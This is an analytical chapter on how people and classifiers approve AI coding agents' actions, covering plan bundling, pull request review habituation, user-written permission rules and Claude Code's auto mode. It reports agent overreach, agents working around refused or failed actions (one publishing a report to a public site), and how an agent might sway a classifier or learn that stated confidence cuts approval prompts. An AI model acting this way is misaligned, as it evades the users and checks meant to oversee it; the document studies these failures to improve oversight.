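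## One decision for many actions: plans, pull requests and standing rules

Approving a whole plan at once saves a person many interruptions, and the request comes early enough that little work is wasted if the person refuses. But a single answer for many actions doesn't let the person accept some and refuse the rest.

### The arithmetic of a bundle

Suppose an agent proposes three actions worth +5, +4 and −6 to the user. A user who decides on each action separately approves the first two and gains 9. If the agent instead asks for one decision on all three, approving is worth 3 and refusing is worth 0, so the user should approve. The harmful action then runs even though the user noticed it and made no mistake. Approving would still be the better choice if the harmful action were worth anything above −9.

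Bundling also saves effort. Suppose each decision takes 1 point of the user's attention, and a bundle takes no longer to judge than a single action. Separate decisions then leave the user with 6 points and the bundle with 2. If the third action is only a slight nuisance worth −0.5, separate decisions still leave 6, but the bundle leaves 7.5. Bundling is better when the harm it lets through is smaller than the effort it saves, so it works well for routine edits but badly when a deletion is among them.

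An interface that lets the user untick one item gets the full 9 points from one request, but only if the user spots the bad item and the others still make sense without it.

Some actions are worth approving only together. For example, renaming a function breaks a program unless the agent also updates the code that calls it. If either change alone is worth −4 and the pair is worth +5, a user who approves only one ends up worse off than before.

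Two actions that are harmless alone can also cause harm together, like copying the invoice rows and then sending a file to the auditor. A bundle that lists both steps gives the user a better chance of noticing the risk.

### Whether people catch bad steps in plans

Many agents write a plan before they act and wait for the user to accept it. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent reads the project and proposes changes but edits nothing until the user approves.

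Approving a plan authorises different things in different systems. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that asks the developer to approve a plan, then asks again before it writes to files for which it has no saved permission. Approving the plan settles the approach but does not grant access. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that can work out from a plan which permissions the agent will need. The user can review and change these permissions before they take effect.

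Either way, the user has to notice what is wrong with the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or setting an alarm. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants had to accept the plans as they were, while others could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

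Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group, and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. Their trust was therefore almost no indication of whether a plan was good.

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, although the agent could take only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got both exchanges done, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8, and success at the alarm task fell from around nine in ten to around eight in ten.

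An agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a correct plan, and a person who approves a step such as "choose an itinerary" hasn't approved any particular itinerary. When the task was to organise a trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 6% of people got the right result when the agent carried out this plan automatically, compared with 23% of those who checked each action.

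The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Newer agents make fewer of these mistakes, but people may not be any better at finding the ones that remain. The flaws were errors and omissions, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would miss a step that went beyond their request.

Asking people a question about a plan may make them read it more critically. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed when choosing it. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.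 A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions was the most effective at stopping people from accepting faulty work, and it didn't increase their mental effort. Asking both questions seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

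These people were reviewing a finished draft along with the plan, and their mistakes had no consequences. Still, the method would be easy to try on agents. Before an agent clears a test database, it could require the user to say what the plan assumes about who else is using the database. Answering takes some knowledge of the situation, unlike clicking "Approve". Asking before every small edit would be too much, but users review a plan only once per task.

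### Pull requests

A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project's code that somebody reviews before they become part of the project. It bundles everything the agent did to the code, sometimes over hours of work. Unlike a plan, it shows the reviewer the result, and the reviewer can object to one line without rejecting the rest.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how people's reviews of agents' pull requests changed with experience. They used records from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, covering about seven months of 2025. The agents were mainly GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The study included 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. It divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

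| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The change in approvals looks large because it is measured between the extremes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% less often and 20% equally often.

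To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written pull requests and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, approval of human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. The two sets of reviews share 728 reviewers, but too few of them had enough reviews in both periods to compare the same people over time.

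So reviewers didn't become more lenient about all pull requests. But better code from agents would also raise approvals for agents alone. And if developers were giving agents more of the easy work, the pull requests they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code is usually good. They may have approved more of it to clear a growing backlog. Or, through habituation, they may have stopped inspecting the code closely after many uneventful reviews.

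They favour habituation over growing trust as the explanation, mainly because of the comments reviewers left. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed steady commented about as much as before. The argument is that reviewers who had only gained trust would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely.

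But I would expect the same pattern if the code had improved, because reviewers mostly comment when they see something wrong.

If the code had fewer faults, a reviewer who was just as careful as before would leave fewer comments and approve more often. All four agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

The study's other checks don't settle the question either. The typical agent pull request didn't get smaller, but size is a weak measure of quality. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, but that includes time spent waiting in a queue. The study also found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, but these are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time.

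The evidence doesn't show how often new and experienced reviewers approve unsafe pull requests. To measure this, independent experts could grade a mix of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates, or a project could plant known defects and count how many pass review. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging reviewers who approve many pull requests in a row, but a careful reviewer would also approve many in a row if the code was good.

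### Standing rules

A standing rule covers actions that no one has proposed yet, so the user can't add up their value. The rule therefore has to allow only actions that are likely to be acceptable.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose permission rules depend mostly on the folder. Agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. One reason is that the agent's settings are stored there, and it might otherwise loosen its own permissions without asking. Submitting a workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

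Limits like these control where an agent acts, which is only part of what a user cares about. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but the developer hadn't asked for.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people are better protected when they write the rules themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

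One group approved or refused each action. Another had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all the overreach. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

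People who wrote rules answered 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they didn't clearly save time, because writing the rules took time. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, though that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through and felt equally in control.

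Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A person approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

| Overreach action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
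| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
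| All requests | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The two columns count different people, so the 26.5-point gap doesn't show that writing a rule makes people more likely to approve overreach. Someone who chose "never" for private information doesn't appear in the right-hand column for bank transactions, because the software refused on their behalf.

Standing "never" rules can raise the approval rate without anyone changing their mind. Suppose four out of ten people would approve an action and six would refuse it. If the agent asks all ten, the approval rate is 40%. If three of the six refusers set a "never" rule, the agent asks only the other seven people, four of whom say yes, and the approval rate rises to 57%.

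Counting every overreach action avoids this problem. In the group that wrote rules, 148 of 245 such actions ran (60.4%), compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about everything. Removing refusers therefore accounts for about 6 of the 26.5 points, and a gap of about 20 points remains.

The remaining gap also may not be due only to writing rules. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, and they made up over half of that group. Among the people assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The groups also differed in how many requests they saw and which ones. The experiment can show that the design as a whole protected people less, but not why they said yes more often. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the dangerous cases were already handled.

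Yan labelled an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but some participants may have wanted the call to the airport, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake. With that action excluded, people still approved 61% of the overreaching requests when their own rule was "ask" and 32% when they were asked about everything. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made people in every group more relaxed.

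The popularity of "ask" makes sense for rules about spending money. Such a rule would have covered both the ride to the airport, which the user needed, and the lounge pass, so "allow" would have let the pass through and "never" would have blocked the ride. That doesn't explain the rules on private information. Everything the agent tried there was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". Their choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known what the agent would try, though it gave them no protection until the request arrived.

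A "never" rule in plain language also needs software that can tell which actions it covers. The experiment used fixed categories, but Yan also built a version in which a language model sorted tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

### Learning rules from past answers

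If people would rather decide case by case, software could infer rules from their decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. They then used a model to predict each person's answers from that person's other answers and those of people with similar preferences.

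The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it answered only if confident. With no history for a person, it was right 66.9% of the time, and a history of one to four queries improved its accuracy substantially. People were fairly consistent across similar situations, which is the best evidence here that past answers reveal lasting preferences.

However, the model was meant to predict people's answers, which weren't always good for them. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often granted too much or too little, and a model that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat those mistakes. The situations were imaginary too, so participants had no unfinished task that depended on their approval.

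Some decisions also depend on facts that no history contains. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who emails an agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The user may be the only one who knows whether this person is a relative. Even if the user approved the same request from a cousin last week, the agent can't tell from that whether the new sender is one too.

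Brigham and colleagues used Janus, a system for testing ways of involving users in permissions, to compare six designs in three scenarios with simulated users. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, but no design was best everywhere, and the results depended on whether the simulated users tired of answering. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan, the tests showed that a rule that suited one case might not suit a later one.

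Hedwig, the coding agent that asks twice, also changes how often it asks. After each decision, it updates a statistical model that scores proposed actions on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. In the demonstration that Shukla and colleagues describe, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary afterwards, and only those below 0.20 needed approval. If the score represents the chance that the developer would approve, Hedwig would run actions scoring between 0.20 and 0.50 even though the developer would probably refuse them.

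Another feature is the agent's stated confidence. In the demonstration, its weight shifted the most, making actions more likely to run without approval when the agent said it was confident. Hedwig doesn't show the agent the scores or weights, but an agent could still learn that sounding confident leads to fewer interruptions.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks after training it on the invented decisions of a cautious developer. Hedwig asked for approval before all four changes that a separate model judged to need it, and before two others. Claude Code, given the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, asked before two of the four, not counting its ordinary permission prompts. For an invented permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when no approval was needed. Each result comes from a single run. No real developers took part, so nobody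 knows whether Hedwig would learn the right lessons from someone who was tired or in a hurry.

### Does repeated approval show a lasting preference?

After a developer approves five changes to a file, for example, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about that file. Even if the developer considered each change carefully, five is a small sample. A developer who would refuse 45% of such changes still has a 5% chance of approving five in a row. It takes 29 approvals in a row to rule out a refusal rate of 10% with the same confidence.

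Those figures hold only if every approval was a real decision. A careful developer might read everything and approve 99% of requests, while a hurried one approves 95% without reading them. The careful developer would then have an 82% chance of approving 20 requests in a row, and the hurried one 36%. If a developer is equally likely to be either, 20 straight approvals raise the chance that they are the careful one only from 50% to 70%. Refusing a single planted harmful request would be much stronger evidence of careful reading.

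Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Many of the developers they surveyed said they skim requests, and one they interviewed said he or she often approved them without much thought because of a deadline. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so a rule learned from personal projects could be too loose for work.

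Even stated preferences don't predict decisions very well. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they wanted an agent to handle some of the same actions. Among people who were then asked about every action, the outcome matched the earlier preference only about 75% of the time, even though the whole session took about 11 minutes.

Past answers can still suggest a rule, which the user then accepts or rejects as a separate decision. If someone has approved several messages to one colleague, Yan proposes, the software could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. The rule could also expire when the task ends, so that an approval given under a deadline doesn't apply to later work.

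Users also need a way to revoke rules. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that few let users change or revoke earlier grants, though most of the five commercial agents they examined did. Hedwig lets a developer withdraw trust for one kind of change without losing the rest of what Hedwig has learned. Revoking one grant may not be enough if another overlaps with it. In *AC4A*, a user who deletes a permission for October may still have a broader one that covers that month, so users have to keep track of overlaps.

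Like an approval, a refusal can be narrow or broad, but current requests rarely let people say which they mean. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after several refusals and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected what they had meant by refusing. An agent that isn't allowed to read a password file may reasonably look for a method that doesn't need the password, but it may also look for the password somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues suggest giving people separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

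## Claude Code: from approving each command to automatic review

Claude Code at first asked a person to approve almost every change, but a second model now reviews most of the risky ones instead. Anthropic has published figures on how people answered the approval requests, which can help assess how much protection their answers gave.

### From prompts to a new default

In 2025, Claude Code could read files freely but asked before changing one or running a command, except for a few harmless commands such as `echo`, which prints text. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 20, 2025) warned that people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve. The article introduced sandboxing, which uses the operating system to confine the agent's commands to certain folders and approved internet hosts. Commands within these limits run without a prompt, and Claude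 Code asks only when a command tries to go beyond them. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use.

A sandbox limits what an action can reach, but an action within those limits may still be one the user didn't want. For example, an agent can delete a day's unsaved changes without leaving the project folder. Sandboxes also hinder work that needs a company server or the wider internet. Anthropic still recommends them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company argues for fixed limits on files, network access and execution rather than relying only on prompts or the model's caution.

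Auto mode came next, in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle path between answering every permission prompt and using `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns the prompts off. It was first a preview for Team plan customers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to enable it.

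Five months later, auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on August 14, Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

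According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode has since become the default on every plan and cloud provider for people using Claude Code 2.1.283 or later in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Newer versions are already in use; Starry Hope's *Claude Code Themes and Mods on Omarchy* describes a November 13 session with version 2.1.323. People who had chosen another mode keep it, though on some plans the software asks them once whether to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data still start in Manual mode, as do scripts that run the agent unattended.

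A user can also enter auto mode by approving a plan. When the agent presents a plan, the user can approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning. The first option bundles approval of the plan with a decision about who reviews the actions that follow.

### How auto mode decides

For each action the agent proposes, Claude Code goes through the same steps and stops at the first that settles the matter:

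1. It checks the user's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule sends it to the person and an "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one that covers every `python` command.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder. Exceptions include edits to git's records and to Claude Code's own settings, and the first read outside the project, which produces a prompt.
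3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, the model that acts as automatic reviewer.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and can try another way.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's written instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved something. Withholding this text is a sensible precaution, because the reviewing models in the experiment by Smith and colleagues repeated claims they couldn't check. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse at catching overreach.

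The precaution also removes useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it. The classifier also wouldn't receive the contents of a Makefile that the agent had only read, so `make clean` could be as uninformative to it as it is to a person.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' work, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged, which cut that figure to 0.4%. But it also released some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped, so the share of 52 real cases of overreach that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss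 rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The written rules are meant to prevent such mistakes. Anthropic's configuration guide distinguishes "soft" blocks, which the user can lift, from "hard" ones. To lift a soft block, the user must name the specific action, so "force-push this branch" works but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Unlike "don't ask again", this approval normally covers only that one action, and the classifier should block the next one.

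A hard block stays in place even if the user explicitly asks for the blocked action. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, or sending code or secrets somewhere they shouldn't go. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard blocks, but a user who rewrites the list without keeping the defaults loses the built-in one.

Claude Code has separate rules for attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. When the software recognises such an attempt, no "allow" rule can approve it, and by default the classifier doesn't review it. In a terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the software denies the deletion if they don't answer in time. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such deletions without asking until the user sends a new message. This suits a user who may have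 left the room, because their absence can't count as approval.

After three ordinary blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code shows the user a normal permission prompt, and approving the action turns auto mode back on. Users can't change these thresholds. In March, a script running with no user present would stop at either threshold. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

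### How people answered the prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so neither figure measures how well people were reviewing. The increase also doesn't show that users became less careful, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, and many users had changed their rules or moved to auto mode in the meantime.

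People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, because a plan arrives once and in ordinary language. But a user who likes most of a plan and wants one step changed can also reject it by choosing "No, keep planning", which takes little effort and sends the agent back to revise it. The high rejection rate also doesn't show that people catch the dangerous steps. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted flawed plans.

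Many users had arranged to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as `python` or `node`, which can run almost anything. These appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent close to unlimited permission. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

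So without auto mode, commands would often have run with no review. Auto mode probably helps these users most, since it suspends their broadest rules and sends the commands those rules covered to the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, unless the user chooses to have every shell command reviewed.

When a user created a standing rule by choosing "don't ask again", Claude Code could save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. The request contained no mention of this. GitLab's *Claude Code*, a guide to removing such secrets, cites a count by the security company Apiiro, which found 104,185 copies of the file in public code repositories in early November 2026, including 1,122 with at least one secret.

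Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo* reports the reply from Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code. He said the software keeps the file out of git when it creates it, so people must have made the leaked files by hand and uploaded them later. He also advised using auto mode. GitLab instead says the protection is a setting on one developer's computer that isn't copied with the project. Either way, a user trying to avoid a repeated question could also have stored a password without realising it.

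### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared people with the classifier on the same dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

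The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
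| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points, and 800 more than the person alone.

People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If they had been equally likely to notice any command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently harder for both people and the classifier to recognise, which makes a second reviewer less useful than the separate catch rates suggest.

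Those six refusals also took a lot of work. If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered nearly 9,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they stopped. In real work, where most sessions contain no dangerous command, the number would be far higher.

However, the experiment only tested people who answered every prompt without knowing what the classifier had decided. People who saw only the blocked actions, with the reason for each block, might do much better, just as most people turned back from malware warnings in browsers. Auto mode does something like this after repeated blocks. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so a prompt at that point may offer little protection unless it makes the reason for the block easy to see.

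The user also knows what they intended, which the classifier has to infer. Asking them about intent, as in "Did you intend to overwrite the shared history?", may therefore be more useful than asking whether a command looks dangerous.

### Did the testers get tired?

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate didn't change with the length of the session.

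Approval fatigue probably explains some of this, but the people who had answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest from the start. A tester who reads every prompt gets through fewer of them, so the late group could contain more people who were always hasty. Suppose careful testers catch 34% of dangerous commands at any point and hasty ones catch none. If half of the early group and 15% of the late group were careful, the catch rate would fall from 17% to about 5% without any change in anyone's attention.

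Longer sessions may also involve different tasks, in which an odd command stands out less. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Randomly assigning the position in advance would help, as long as the analysis accounted for people who finished before reaching the prompt.

Even if fatigue explains the entire decline, it accounts for only 12 percentage points. About 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early, so reducing the number of prompts might only bring approvals back down to that rate. Something else must explain most of the failures, such as habits from other software, the rarity of dangerous commands or a belief that nothing bad could happen in a study.

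### How far the result applies to real work

The last possibility is serious because the testers weren't working on their own projects. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the people they surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who assumed the study's computers were disposable could reasonably have approved a command they would refuse on a laptop holding their own files.

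This effect would have to be very large to reverse the result. If developers working in their own projects approved dangerous commands half as often as the testers did, they would still catch only 57%. So the classifier probably does better than people on commands like these, although the testers' 13.6% may be a poor estimate of the share a working developer would catch.

The commands are another limit. Anthropic calls them clearly dangerous but doesn't list them in its article. They also replaced whatever the agent had been about to do, so many may have had no connection to the task. Such commands should be easier for a classifier that compares actions with the user's instructions to catch than overreach, where an agent goes too far in trying to do something the user wants. That may be why it missed 11% of the commands here, compared with 17% of the real cases of overreach in March, although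 Anthropic had also changed the classifier in between.

Those earlier cases show that people catch some overreach in their own work. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. An action that nobody noticed wouldn't be in the collection, so the cases can't show how often employees catch overreach. The classifier would have let some of the collected actions through.

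The experiment's results also don't include how many harmless requests either reviewer refused. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that Anthropic's classifier is far from blocking everything, and Gusto, a payroll company, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Neither number comes from the testers' sessions, so the 13.6% and 89% can't be compared with how often each reviewer approved harmless requests.

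Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product. It chose the commands, built the classifier and used the result to justify a decision it was announcing. An outside group could repeat the experiment with only a realistic prompt and a command that never runs. In the most useful version, developers would work on their own code, the commands would vary in how dangerous they are, and some developers would see the classifier's reason.

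### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm it contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

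These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. For example, suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all of those, plus enough others to bring the totals to 1,000 flagged manual sessions and 2,625 flagged auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though serious harm was equally common in both. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many there were in total.

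Users also chose their mode at that time, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so users who followed this advice would have used manual approval where serious harm was most likely. Manual mode also works with older models that auto mode doesn't support, and these may make more mistakes. But auto mode sessions can run longer without stopping, and more actions mean more chances to do harm.

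It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions a person had seen. Nearly half of command-line users allow some commands in advance, so a Manual mode session can include many commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison therefore supports auto mode as a replacement for what people were actually doing, but it is weaker evidence of how auto mode compares with a person who reads each request.

The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, which makes it less likely that a few unusual sessions caused it. The selection problem remains, because it could affect every level in the same way. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and examined a sample of all their sessions would provide much stronger evidence.

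### What developers say about their own reviewing

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people, 12 of whom used Claude Code. In their survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. A far smaller share of testers caught the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

The two results can both be true, because they come from different people and someone can read a request carefully without recognising the harm. Many respondents said they focused on one part of a request, with 31.8% checking which file it named and 25.2% looking at the command or title. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Adjusting attention to the apparent risk is a reasonable way to save effort, but it requires people to notice that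 a request is unusual before they have read it closely.

Respondents also described firm limits. For example, 56.1% said they would never give an agent root access, which allows control of the whole computer, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. The experiment suggests that people may not keep to such limits after a series of routine prompts. For those who do hold them, a standing "deny" rule would enforce the limits more reliably than relying on their memory when a request arrives.

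The one-third of respondents who said they had become less careful were describing a much longer period than one session, so the cause could be different from that of the testers' lower catch rate after 50 prompts. The survey recruited volunteers partly through social media and professional contacts, so its percentages may not represent developers in general.

### What an agent does after a refusal

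After several refusals, one developer's Codex agent carried on by another route, and the developer felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Salerno and colleagues point out that this wasn't necessarily a breach, because an agent may find an acceptable alternative.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer alternative, following an instruction from the software to do so and not to try to get around the decision. This is often what the user would want.

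An agent whose action is refused may try a worse alternative. One of Anthropic's own incidents shows the same behavior after an ordinary failure. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and decided to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. It kept the goal and dropped a condition that the user had probably taken for granted. The classifier blocked the second attempt, and the software asked the user what to do.

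Every new attempt also gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent tries three dangerous routes to the same result, and the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each one. At least one gets through about 30% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because alternatives are often harmless, and a classifier that recognises one dangerous route will often recognise the next. Still, the number of blocked attempts allowed before a person steps in matters as well as the classifier's accuracy on a single command.

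Not every refusal leads to a workaround. In the session Starry Hope describes, the writers were using Manual mode to add a footer to a small website. They approved the edit to the page but refused one to the stylesheet. Claude left the stylesheet alone and told them so. This was an easy case because the footer worked without the stylesheet edit.

In harder cases, the agent has to guess whether a plain "no" refuses one action or a whole approach. Claude Code gives users several ways to be more specific, but each has a weakness. A standing rule is firm, but it matches commands literally, so an "ask" rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing in a chosen folder. An instruction such as "don't push" covers the whole approach, because the classifier judges later actions by what they do. But Claude Code doesn't save the instruction as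 a rule, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to make room.

A hard block written in ordinary language comes closest to ruling out an approach permanently. It covers different ways of doing the same thing, and it stays in force even if the agent keeps trying or the user later asks for the blocked action. But the classifier still has to recognise each variation, and the user has to write the block in the settings, which few people are likely to do in the middle of a task.

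## How chat, desktop and browser agents ask, and the rules their makers publish

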